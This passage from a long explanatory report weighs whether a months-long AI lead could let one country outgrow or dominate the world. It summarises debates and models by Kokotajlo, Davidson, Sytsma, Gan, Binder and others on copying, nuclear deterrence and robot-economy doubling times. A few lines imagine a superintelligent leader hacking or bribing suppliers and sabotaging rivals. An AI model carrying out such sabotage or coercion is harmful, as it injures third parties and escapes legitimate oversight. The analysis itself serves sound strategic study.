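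He argues that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thinks Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. He says he is no historian, and his imagined wars are between countries without nuclear weapons, whereas 30-year-old nuclear missiles can still destroy cities.

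Kokotajlo also uses a simple model to show how a project could get so far ahead. In the model, every project can use all public ideas plus the ones it has kept secret. The project with the most secrets leads, even if the others together innovate faster. He thought leaks would not speed up along with research, because people would still do the leaking. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy was much harder to seal than one AI project.

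He later found a mistake in this argument. He had mixed up a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a fixed stock of secret ideas buys only a tenth of the time. A leader that gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources would therefore see its lead in months shrink as progress sped up. Kokotajlo still thought a short lead would be enough, but he now thought it much harder to keep. (A reader suggested that the lead in ideas might be what decides a war, in which case the mistake does less damage. Kokotajlo thought that might be right.)

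Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree again in the 2025 comments about the speed of copying. Kokotajlo argues that a country whose technology advances 100 times faster than normal has little to fear from engineers who take its products apart at the normal human pace, because a design will be obsolete by the time they have copied it. He also expects rivals to stop getting information from leaks and spying. Davidson doubts that spies ever mattered as much as published results and products on sale. He also sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues.

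Davidson and Kokotajlo found that they had been picturing different followers. Davidson assumed that followers would have capable AI of their own or could buy it, while Kokotajlo assumed that they would rely on human engineers. Kokotajlo agreed that followers with equally good AI might also copy almost 100 times faster. Davidson accepted that AI six months behind might be far too weak during a software explosion like the one in *AI 2027*. He estimated that the gap was roughly equal to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

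Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether the leader would keep its advantage. Davidson expects AI progress to level off eventually. Followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and if industry still had years of growth ahead, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo accepts this reasoning but expects the industrial explosion to begin before the software explosion ends. He thinks the leader will already own over half of the capital that matters for further growth by the time the follower's AI is good enough. He also expects the leader to use its six-month lead to sabotage its rivals. Davidson thinks Kokotajlo's strongest argument is that sabotage could secure a long monopoly.

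Kokotajlo says that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead. A country that starts with 5% of the world's industrial capital must multiply it by 19 to match everyone else, which means doubling it about every six weeks for six months. If its capital doubles every three months instead, it ends up with 17% of the world's total. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether capital will double even that quickly within a few months of the software explosion.

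Existing companies could slow the leader down further. ASML, for instance, could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for the follower to make a better one. Kokotajlo replies that a superintelligent leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go straight to its suppliers. Davidson answers that ASML keeps its secrets offline and in people's heads, and that going around it would take the leader many months. A delay that long could use up a six-month lead.

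### Military force and nuclear deterrence

Davidson deliberately set aside the possibility that other countries would intervene militarily to stop the leader from pulling ahead. Kokotajlo's claim about small countries also holds only if nobody attacks the leader or imposes a severe embargo.

An informal model like Davidson's can show what the conclusion requires, such as more than half of world output and tight control over technology, but not how likely those conditions are. It also treats output as a single quantity, though growth needs chips, roads and robots in the right proportions. Sytsma's model for RAND explicitly includes more of the feedbacks, but it too depends on assumed rates of copying.

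Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that outgrowing the world would not lead to domination as long as nuclear deterrence held. By his figures, the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. If two countries started equal, one would need a lead of almost four doublings to reach the ratio that the United States already has over Russia. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the United States has never devoted most of its output to defeating Russia's arsenal. Winter-Levy also told 80,000 Hours that deterrence does not rule out coercion or intense competition.

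Davidson agreed that he should have dealt with nuclear deterrence. He replied that a country which settled space could control the long-run future even if Russia and North Korea stayed independent on Earth, though he admitted this is not quite what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage. He also thinks that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which at some point would probably let the leader remove a rival's second-strike capability. He called this second argument more speculative and did not estimate how large the lead would have to be.

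## Simulations of a leader and a follower

In Davidson's argument, one country pulls away because it starts out larger. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, starts with two equal blocs, gives one a temporary head start in AGI, and works out whether the gap then closes or widens. He calls the result a "decisive economic advantage" if feedback widens the early lead and the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. He leaves open whether such a lead would bring military dominance, which he thinks depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice.

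### The three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. Each is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity and 1 means that the leader is 2.7 times ahead. The technology gap, x, compares how much a unit of labour produces, whether human or AI. The deployment gap, z, compares how much labour each economy has per person once its working AI is counted. The hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centres and power available to run AI. The gaps change each year as follows:

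dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. They widen the three gaps for a set number of months and then fade. Each λ is the effect of a gap's size on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up, for example by copying, and positive if a larger gap grows faster.

The remaining terms link the gaps to each other. The leader learns how to improve AI by running it at scale (β), and better AI has more uses (ρ). If the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, τ holds deployment back. The leader then learns only from what it can run, so h replaces z in the first equation. A richer bloc also buys more hardware (μ), and y is the gap in income per person.

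That income gap, y, is 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where k is the gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. With "fast capital", investment follows productivity at once and y equals x + z. With "slow capital", k moves towards y at only 7% to 12% a year. If x + z is 1, the leader's income is initially 2.7 times the follower's with fast capital, but only twice the follower's with slow capital.

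The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour in every task, and therefore that machines can run industry. Its ratios are per person, but a contest between interceptors and warheads depends on total output. If the leader has a quarter of the follower's population, as the United States roughly does relative to China, a 100-fold gap per person is a 25-fold gap in total output.

### How a lead can widen without self-improving AI

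Sytsma treats a positive λ₁, which makes the technology gap widen by itself, as an intelligence explosion. But he also finds that a lead can widen when λ₁ is negative and technology leaks to the follower. With plenty of hardware, the condition is

βρ > λ₁λ₂

The reasoning is easiest to follow one step at a time:

1. A technology gap of x adds ρx a year to the deployment gap, which grows until its own decay offsets the gain. It settles at ρx divided by the size of λ₂.
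2. The leader learns from that extra deployment, which adds β times as much to its technology gap each year.
3. Meanwhile the follower's copying removes λ₁x a year. The gap widens if the leader learns faster than the follower copies.

Suppose copying halves the technology gap every five years (λ₁ = −0.14) and the deployment gap halves about every three years (λ₂ = −0.225). The lead then widens if βρ is greater than the product of the two decay rates, 0.0315. It widens when β and ρ are both 0.2 (βρ = 0.04) and fades when both are 0.15 (βρ = 0.0225).

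When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead turn higher income into more hardware, run more AI, learn from it and earn still more. This loop widens the lead if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

The range for μ corresponds to spending an extra 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The lower figure is close to current world spending on cloud computing, and the upper one is a wartime mobilisation. If the hardware gap decays at 20% a year and technology leaks as in the last example, the lead widens with a μ of 0.1 whenever β is above 0.14. With a μ of 0.01, β would have to exceed 2.7, but the model only allows values from 0 to 1.

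Scarce hardware can therefore slow a leader without stopping it. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three gaps decay at 20% a year but β and ρ are both 0.9. With unlimited hardware, the logarithm of the technology ratio would eventually double about every year. Once hardware runs short, the equations give a doubling time of about four and a half years.

### What the runs produced

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with 500 runs for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of capital adjustment. He drew nearly every other quantity at random from a range in which all values were equally likely. His benchmark for an extreme outcome is a 100-fold gap in income per person, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the populations are equal, a leader that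 far ahead could spend a tenth of its income on hardware, and that would be ten times the follower's total income.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
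| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more likely but hardly changes how often the gap closes. The feedback rates decide whether a gap closes or widens, and the head start only sets how large it is to begin with. (A head start here is a period of faster progress, not a calendar lead. At the middle of Sytsma's range, and before any feedback, three months of it leaves the leader's technology 13% ahead and 24 months leaves it 2.7 times ahead.)

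The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the case, count as diverging but don't reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years. In these runs, the leader's final income averages only 1.3 times the follower's. This is probably a geometric mean, because about 1% of all runs end with a gap of 50 to 100 times, which would pull an ordinary average well above 1.3. Either way, many of the leads that count as "decisive" would be of little use against a nuclear arsenal after two decades.

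Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a self-widening technology gap. Of the rest, 80 reached it through hardware investment and two through learning from deployment alone. Leaders that begin by learning from deployment usually run short of hardware as they expand, and their advantage then grows mainly through hardware investment.

Runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and runs without it generally took longer. So even when a head start of a few months leads to an enormous gap, a nuclear-armed follower has years to respond as it grows.

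### How much the assumed ranges decide

The range for λ₁, the technology gap's effect on itself, matters most. Sytsma draws λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws are positive. The deployment gap's own rate is always negative, so any positive λ₁ meets the first condition above and leads to divergence. The range alone therefore determines that more than three fifths of the runs diverge.

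The results differ sharply depending on the sign of λ₁. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive rate, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative rate, only 82, or about 5%, reached it, and in more than half the gap closed. If the chance of a self-widening technology gap were 25% and the rest of the model were correct, about 24% of runs would be expected to reach a 100-fold gap, instead of 51%. If the chance were 10%, about 13% would.

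Sytsma acknowledges that the top of the range has no historical precedent, and he presents the results as patterns in the model rather than forecasts. Still, his claim that divergence is common depends on the range he chose.

Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. AI software currently improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, and automated research might make progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes that progress becomes four times as fast, that half of software progress is relevant to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. That gives 0.53, which he rounds down. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the result would be 0.21.

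There is also a problem with how the model uses this number. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, in logarithmic units a year, but the equation multiplies λ₁ by the existing gap. A value of 0.5 therefore produces the estimated speed only when the gap is exactly 1. The leader pulls away more slowly than estimated when the gap is smaller, and faster when it is larger.

If the gap starts at zero and widens by a steady 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is about 150 times as good as the follower's after ten years. If the gap starts at 0.25 and grows at a yearly rate of 0.5 times its own size, the leader's technology is more than a quadrillion times as good by then, even without the model's other feedbacks. The leader's technology becomes 100 times as good after about six years in the second case, compared with nine in the first.

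The ranges for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, have even less empirical support, and Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either. If the two decay rates are at the middle of their negative ranges, 85% of the possible draws satisfy the condition for divergence with plentiful hardware. His robustness checks vary capital's share of income, depreciation, the 100-fold benchmark and the settings of the illustrative cases, but not the range for λ₁.

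In the model, catching up also doesn't get easier as the gap grows. If it did, the gap would stay finite, as Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote, and its size would depend on how quickly the effect strengthened. Suppose there is no other feedback and λ₁ starts at 0.2. If λ₁ falls by 0.05 for each unit of the technology gap, the leader's technology settles at 55 times the follower's. If it falls by 0.1 per unit, the leader's technology settles at 7.4 times the follower's.

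The model leaves out trade in goods, alliances and force. Trade could spread the leader's technology but also make the follower less inclined to develop its own. Allies could supply hardware that the follower lacks, and an attack could end the contest before the ratios grow large.

Different assumptions about the two countries can reverse the effect of automation. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China with many interacting agents. The United States keeps a steady lead while AI assists human workers. Once AI produces on its own, growth depends mainly on the number and capability of a country's AI agents, and China has a good chance of catching up because its agents are increasing quickly in both. Sytsma's blocs differ only in their head start, so his model can't show a follower benefiting from faster growth in its AI agents.

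### What late intervention achieves

Sytsma also tests whether a follower can still change the outcome after falling well behind. He takes the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, returns to the moment when the leader's income first passed five times the follower's, and changes the feedback rates from then on to represent one of two policy packages. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

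Without self-improving AI, denial prevents a 100-fold gap within the 20 years in 67.5% of runs at medium strength and 92.8% at full strength. When full-strength denial fails, it delays the gap by nearly seven years on average. Containment prevents the gap in at most 19.3% of runs. These percentages are based on only about 80 runs.

With self-improving AI, denial at full strength prevents a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of runs and delays it by 1.3 years in the rest. Containment prevents it in less than 1% of runs. Strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it starts early enough, and Sytsma concludes that timing can matter more than the strength of the effort.

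But the poor results against self-improving AI are due in good part to the small effects assumed for the policies. Denial lowers λ₁ by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06, depending on its strength. The positive part of the range is 0.5 wide, so these changes would turn 4%, 8% or 12% of the positive draws negative. In the simulations, denial prevents a 100-fold gap in 3.0%, 6.2% and 11.5% of cases, close to those shares. A policy that lowered λ₁ by 0.25 would turn half of the positive draws negative, though Sytsma doesn't test one that strong. In practice, a follower could attempt denial only if the leader depended on chips, materials or equipment that the follower or its allies controlled.

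### A model with much faster copying

Gan models AI capability instead of income, and the follower in his model copies far more quickly. His scale runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers this distance in 18 months. If F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, the follower's monthly progress is

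dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × q(B) + δ × max(F − B, 0)

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows with computing power at rate γ. The term q(B) measures how much the follower's existing AI speeds up that research. The second part is copying, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower catches up. Gan sets δ at 10.6%.

If the leader halts with a gap of G and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed a, the follower catches up after

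T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

In his main case, Gan chose δ and a to reproduce the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time mentioned earlier, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other times below follow from the full model, in which computing power keeps growing.

| Follower's situation when the leader halts | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| Main case | 12.0 |
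| Copying at half the rate | 14.9 |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Copying supplies 41% of its initial progress instead of 81% | 7.6 |
| No copying, but enough research of its own to keep pace at first | 6.0 |
| No copying, and as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |
| Main case, after both sides have paused for 12 months | 8.6 |
| Main case, after both sides have paused for 24 months | 5.7 |

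A follower that relies on its own research catches up sooner than one that relies on copying, even though both start six months behind. During a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both sides keep adding computing power, so the later a follower breaks the agreement, the faster it closes the gap.

Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but does little to help it move ahead. In Gan's main case, when the two have equal capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. If the follower secretly continues its research through a 36-month pause, it overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, less than four months after it restarts. To stay ahead without pausing, the leader needs to use only about 0.86% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

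A lead can therefore be small even if it is easy to keep. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, as constant-rate copying limited the output ratio earlier. If the follower's own research speed, a, is 13% of the leader's, the follower settles about eight months behind. Even with no research of its own, it would settle less than ten months behind. If its factories also lagged by eight months, the leader would have 1.6 times the follower's output if output doubled every year, and between six and seven times if it doubled every three months.

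Gan's copying rate is equivalent to about 1.28 a year, a half-life of six and a half months. The fastest rate in Sytsma's range is 0.30. Using 1.28 in Sytsma's conditions, with the other decay rates at the middle of their ranges, cuts the share of draws that diverge from 85% to 35% when hardware is plentiful. No draws would diverge when hardware is scarce.

The two rates, however, measure different things. Gan's follower copies AI research, which it can get from published methods or stolen files, while Sytsma's has to absorb technology across a whole economy.

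## Estimates of how fast automated industry could double

A follower that copies the leader's technology still has to build its own factories, at a speed that depends on how much steel, machinery and electricity each one requires. Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated a growth rate from government records of those quantities. Other researchers have estimated doubling times ranging from days to years, reasoning from wages, animals and the output of today's robot makers.

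### From purchase records to a growth rate

Binder's method builds on input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists electricity, ore and machining. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the latest full set of tables covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

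The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. At that maximum, every industry grows at the same rate g, and the industries' outputs, written together as x, satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces capital that wears out, and gKx is the new capital they need to grow. Only one value of g gives every industry a positive output, and the same calculation gives each industry's best size relative to the others.

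Suppose a simplified economy has two industries, steel mills and machine shops. Together they own 150 machines, and robots do all the work.

1. The mills have 100 machines, which make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year.
2. The shops have 50 machines, which turn that steel into 100 new machines, at ten tonnes each.
3. A tenth of the stock, or 15 machines, wears out each year. The stock therefore gains 85 machines, or 57% of its size.

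If new machines start work immediately, the stock grows at a compound rate of 0.57 a year and doubles every 1.2 years. Growth depends heavily on how the machines are divided between the mills and the shops. With 50 machines in the mills and 100 in the shops, the mills would make only enough steel for 50 new machines a year. Three quarters of the shops' machines would stand idle, and the stock would gain 35 machines a year instead of 85.

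Binder recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That was a much easier problem, because the American economy of 1950 still resembled that of 1945, while an economy growing at von Neumann's maximum would have a very different mix of industries from today's.

### Binder's results for the United States

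Binder applied the method to 402 US industries, replacing human labour with robots and computer chips at estimated prices, and found that output would double about once a year. With construction delays included, it still doubles in well under two years. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks, so labour becomes a small cost and growth depends mainly on how long it takes to reproduce ordinary machinery and buildings.

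His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives growth rates under successively less favourable assumptions. The table converts these rates into doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run at wartime hours | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
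| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to start work, buildings 6 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, so "about a year" is a fair summary if the country reinvests everything. In the last row, the country reinvests somewhat more than half, and output doubles in 15 to 26 months. Binder's separate figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output is within that range. A two-year lead gives an output ratio of 6.3 if output doubles every nine months, but only 1.6 if it doubles every 36.

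The result is more sensitive to the price of robots than Binder's article suggests. He writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In the technical series, that rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now. A two-year lead would then give an output ratio of 1.9 instead of 3.2.

Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne after several doublings, but this barely changes the growth rate. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of what remains. At wartime hours, switching to nuclear power would raise the doubling time from about 11 months to 17, and switching to solar panels with four hours of battery storage would raise it to 18. The solar figure is probably too low, because four hours of storage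 would not get a grid through a long winter night.

Construction delays lengthen the doubling time by a larger proportion when growth is faster. In the two-industry example, a one-year wait between making a machine and using it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.9. If machines were twice as productive, the doubling time would be seven months without the wait and about 13 months with it. Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months. Because builders commit materials gradually, the average piece of capital would then wait only half that time. If the average wait for buildings were two years instead, the economy would still double in about 17 months at wartime hours.

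All these figures assume the production methods of 2017, which suit expensive human workers and cheap capital. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that methods better suited to a robot economy would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new inventions. Such an economy could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. It could also use cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years is worth little more than a short-lived one if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten years.

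The most surprising reduction in doubling time comes from using old production methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne. If robots make workers cheap, industry built on the older design grows faster. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate implied by American production methods has more than halved since 1947. When he combines old and new methods only for goods he can compare in physical units, and leaves out what human workers need, he gets a doubling time of a little over seven months. He is less sure of the changes that would bring it down to four months.

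Tables for other rich countries give growth rates close to the American one, which supports the assumption that a leader and a follower would double at about the same speed. China may be an exception. Binder could not get detailed enough tables for developing countries, but he suspects that their more labour-intensive methods would allow faster growth. A follower with such an industry might grow faster than the leader once both had robots.

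### The years before fast growth

No country could begin at the maximum rate, because it would have the wrong mix of factories. To reach maximum growth, the United States would have to raise machinery from 1.1% of its output today to about 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

Adding consumer goods to the two-industry example shows how long the change can take. Suppose another 700 machines make food and clothing, and the country keeps that number constant. It now has 850 machines, of which 85 wear out each year. The mills and shops still make 100, so only 15 are left for expansion, and the economy initially grows at 1.8% a year. If all the spare machines go to the mills and shops, the surplus grows each year. The total stock doubles after about six years, again in just under two more, and a third time in another year and a half.

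Binder modelled this transition with the 2017 tables, grouping the industries into 71 sectors. He found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would grow slowly, taking four years to double and two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of capital. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Physical goods would at first get more expensive because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

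If electricity is a proxy for total output, a lead gives a much smaller advantage in this period than it does later. The table shows the leader's output divided by the follower's, calculated from the average doubling time in each phase.

| Phase | Doubling time | 6-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 years | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Second doubling | 2 years | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
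| Mature growth | 1 year | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |

A one-year lead therefore gives the leader 19% more output than an equal rival during the first doubling, compared with 100% more once both countries' output doubles every year. The advantage is smaller than 19% for the first year or two because growth starts slowly. In the toy economy, a country with a one-year lead is 2% ahead when the follower starts and 29% ahead when the leader's output has doubled. On Binder's schedule, a one-year lead would begin to approach its full value about six years after AGI.

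The leader would be further ahead in machinery than in electricity. If machinery rises from 1.1% to 17% of output over four years while total output doubles, machinery production grows about 31-fold, doubling roughly every ten months. A one-year lead would then give the leader about 2.4 times the follower's machinery output, but only 1.2 times its electricity. These shares are in today's prices, which Binder warns against taking too literally. Some of that machinery could make weapons, but machines assigned to weapons wouldn't be building more machines, so early rearmament would delay the fast growth.

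### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect large gains before robots are common. They call their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note and divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Labourers might wear phones or other sensors through which AI watches their work and tells them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, which they get by multiplying three factors:

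- Workers become about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- Firms become about three times as productive, because the top firms are about that far ahead of the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave desk jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is 12, which they round down. The factor of three for firms looks too high. Using official American data, Binder estimates that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 1.5 times as much as the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. Replacing the factor of three with a gain of about 15% would reduce the total from 12 to between four and five. Even that increase would require much more steel, power and equipment, and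 better instructions to workers can supply only part of what is needed.

Unlike compound growth, a one-time gain would also give the leader only a temporary advantage in output. If AI direction raised output tenfold within a year, a country with a one-year lead would briefly produce ten times as much as an equal rival. If the gain took three years, the leader's output would peak at 2.2 times its rival's. In both cases the gap would close as the follower adopted the same methods, though the leader would keep whatever it had built in the meantime. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage within about the length of its lead.

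In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the first doublings to take about a year with current physical technology and plentiful AI. In one of their two methods, they imagine humanoid robots that have to build their own factories from scratch without human help. As a check, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. An appendix concludes with a longer estimate of "a few years". A two-year lead would produce an output ratio of 4 if doubling takes one year, but only 1.6 if it takes three.

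Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to speed up, because manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it. In many industries, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production, and in the economy as a whole they halve after about three. A robot that is twice as easy to make can multiply twice as fast, so they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

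If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, then after about six years the number of robots would be doubling in less than a week. If the doubling time halves after every five doublings instead, reaching that rate would take about ten years. In the faster case, a leader with a one-year head start would have four times as many robots as the follower four and a half years after the leader began, and more than 1,000 times as many by the end of the leader's sixth year. The 1,000-fold lead depends on learning continuing at the same pace through 18 doublings, which would multiply the number of robots by about 260,000.

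The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could then fall to days or weeks, based on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats take weeks. This shows that a complex thing can copy itself quickly, but no animal makes the tools and materials of an industrial economy.

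Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate the learning curve. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power a hundred trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as anyone has made. By the time industry had made that many, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the rate of learning. Nothing like a factory could double in less than a second, which is a reason to distrust extrapolating the curve so far. They acknowledge that growth would be slower if some necessary kind of machine or building improved more slowly than robots.

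Energy might be one such limit, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* argued. A solar panel takes time to generate the energy that went into making it, and a solar-powered economy cannot double faster than that. Another commenter replied that this takes about a year only with current panels, and that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Duckweed is convincing evidence that physics allows faster doubling, but an industry that starts with today's panels would first have to invent better ones.

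### How fast companies make robots now

Measurements of actual production show slower growth. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though the doubling time varies widely.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
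| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

They put little weight on the figure for humanoids. Production is starting from a tiny base, and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing because few humanoids can yet do useful work. Robotic arms, which do real work in factories, have the slowest growth. But their limited abilities have so far held down demand, and a machine that could replace most manual workers would face a very different market.

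To allow for that, Denain and Rivière looked at sudden surges in demand, such as wartime orders for tanks and drones. In the closest cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would cut the doubling time for established types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. At those speeds, a country with a one-year lead would produce 1.7 to 2.3 times as much as its rival, close to the ratio that Binder's mature economy would give.

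The supply of parts would be the first limit on humanoid robot production. Each joint needs a reducer, a precise gearbox that turns a motor's speed into force. A humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if every reducer went into one. That is 30 times the output in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

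This cap can rise, since reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer production 10 to 30 times by 2030. If the surge began at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Reaching Binder's figure of tens of millions of robots within a few years would require either a better outcome than they estimate or robots that help build robots.

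Denain and Rivière mostly leave that feedback out and assume that people run the factories, so their figures describe only the beginning and cannot be used to refute an estimate of how fast a mature robot economy would grow. But a short lead would have to produce its advantage at the beginning, and their figures for building factories suggest that the lead could shrink before production starts. A new factory takes six to nine months in China with no limit on spending, and two years or more in most Western countries.

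Suppose an American company develops the software for capable robots a year before a Chinese one, and each starts building a factory as soon as it has the software. The Chinese factory opens 18 to 21 months after the American breakthrough, and the American factory opens after at least 24. The United States could avoid most of this delay by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months, but it has a limited number of them. Existing factories and suppliers could therefore matter as much as a lead in software.

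### Economists who expect little acceleration

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. In the best-known low estimate, Daron Acemoglu put AI's total contribution to American GDP at about 1% over ten years. Binder objects that this result depends on assuming AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities for the whole decade. He argues in his technical series that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that machines won't replace all human labour, which is a claim more about technology than economics.

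That answers Acemoglu's figure, but it also shows that Binder's result depends heavily on complete automation. He assumes AI that can do everything people do and infers that it could also run robots. Someone who doubts that robots will soon do the less predictable half of factory and construction work can accept his arithmetic and still expect slow growth.

A second disagreement is about the role of new ideas in growth. In standard theory, a country at the technological frontier can keep growing only if it finds new ideas, because extra machines are of little use without extra workers to run them. Binder replies that this limit disappears once an economy can manufacture workers. Tamay Besiroglu makes a different case for fast growth in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk. He argues that standard models themselves predict much faster growth, "at least for a while", if AI can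 substitute for human labour, because any number of people or machines can use the same idea at once.

Economists also point out that a few tasks which machines cannot do may hold back everything else. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do them. If machines can do 19 tasks in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of human workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If those tasks proved harder than he expects, a leader would stall at that point and its follower would catch up. The argument also assumes that displaced workers can quickly learn specialist jobs, such as an accountant learning to repair machine tools.

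*Explosive growth from AI automation* considers nine objections of this kind, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. It concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted for now. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. In his introduction to the EA Forum copy, Vasco Grilo says he thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

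### Frozen technology, permits and politics

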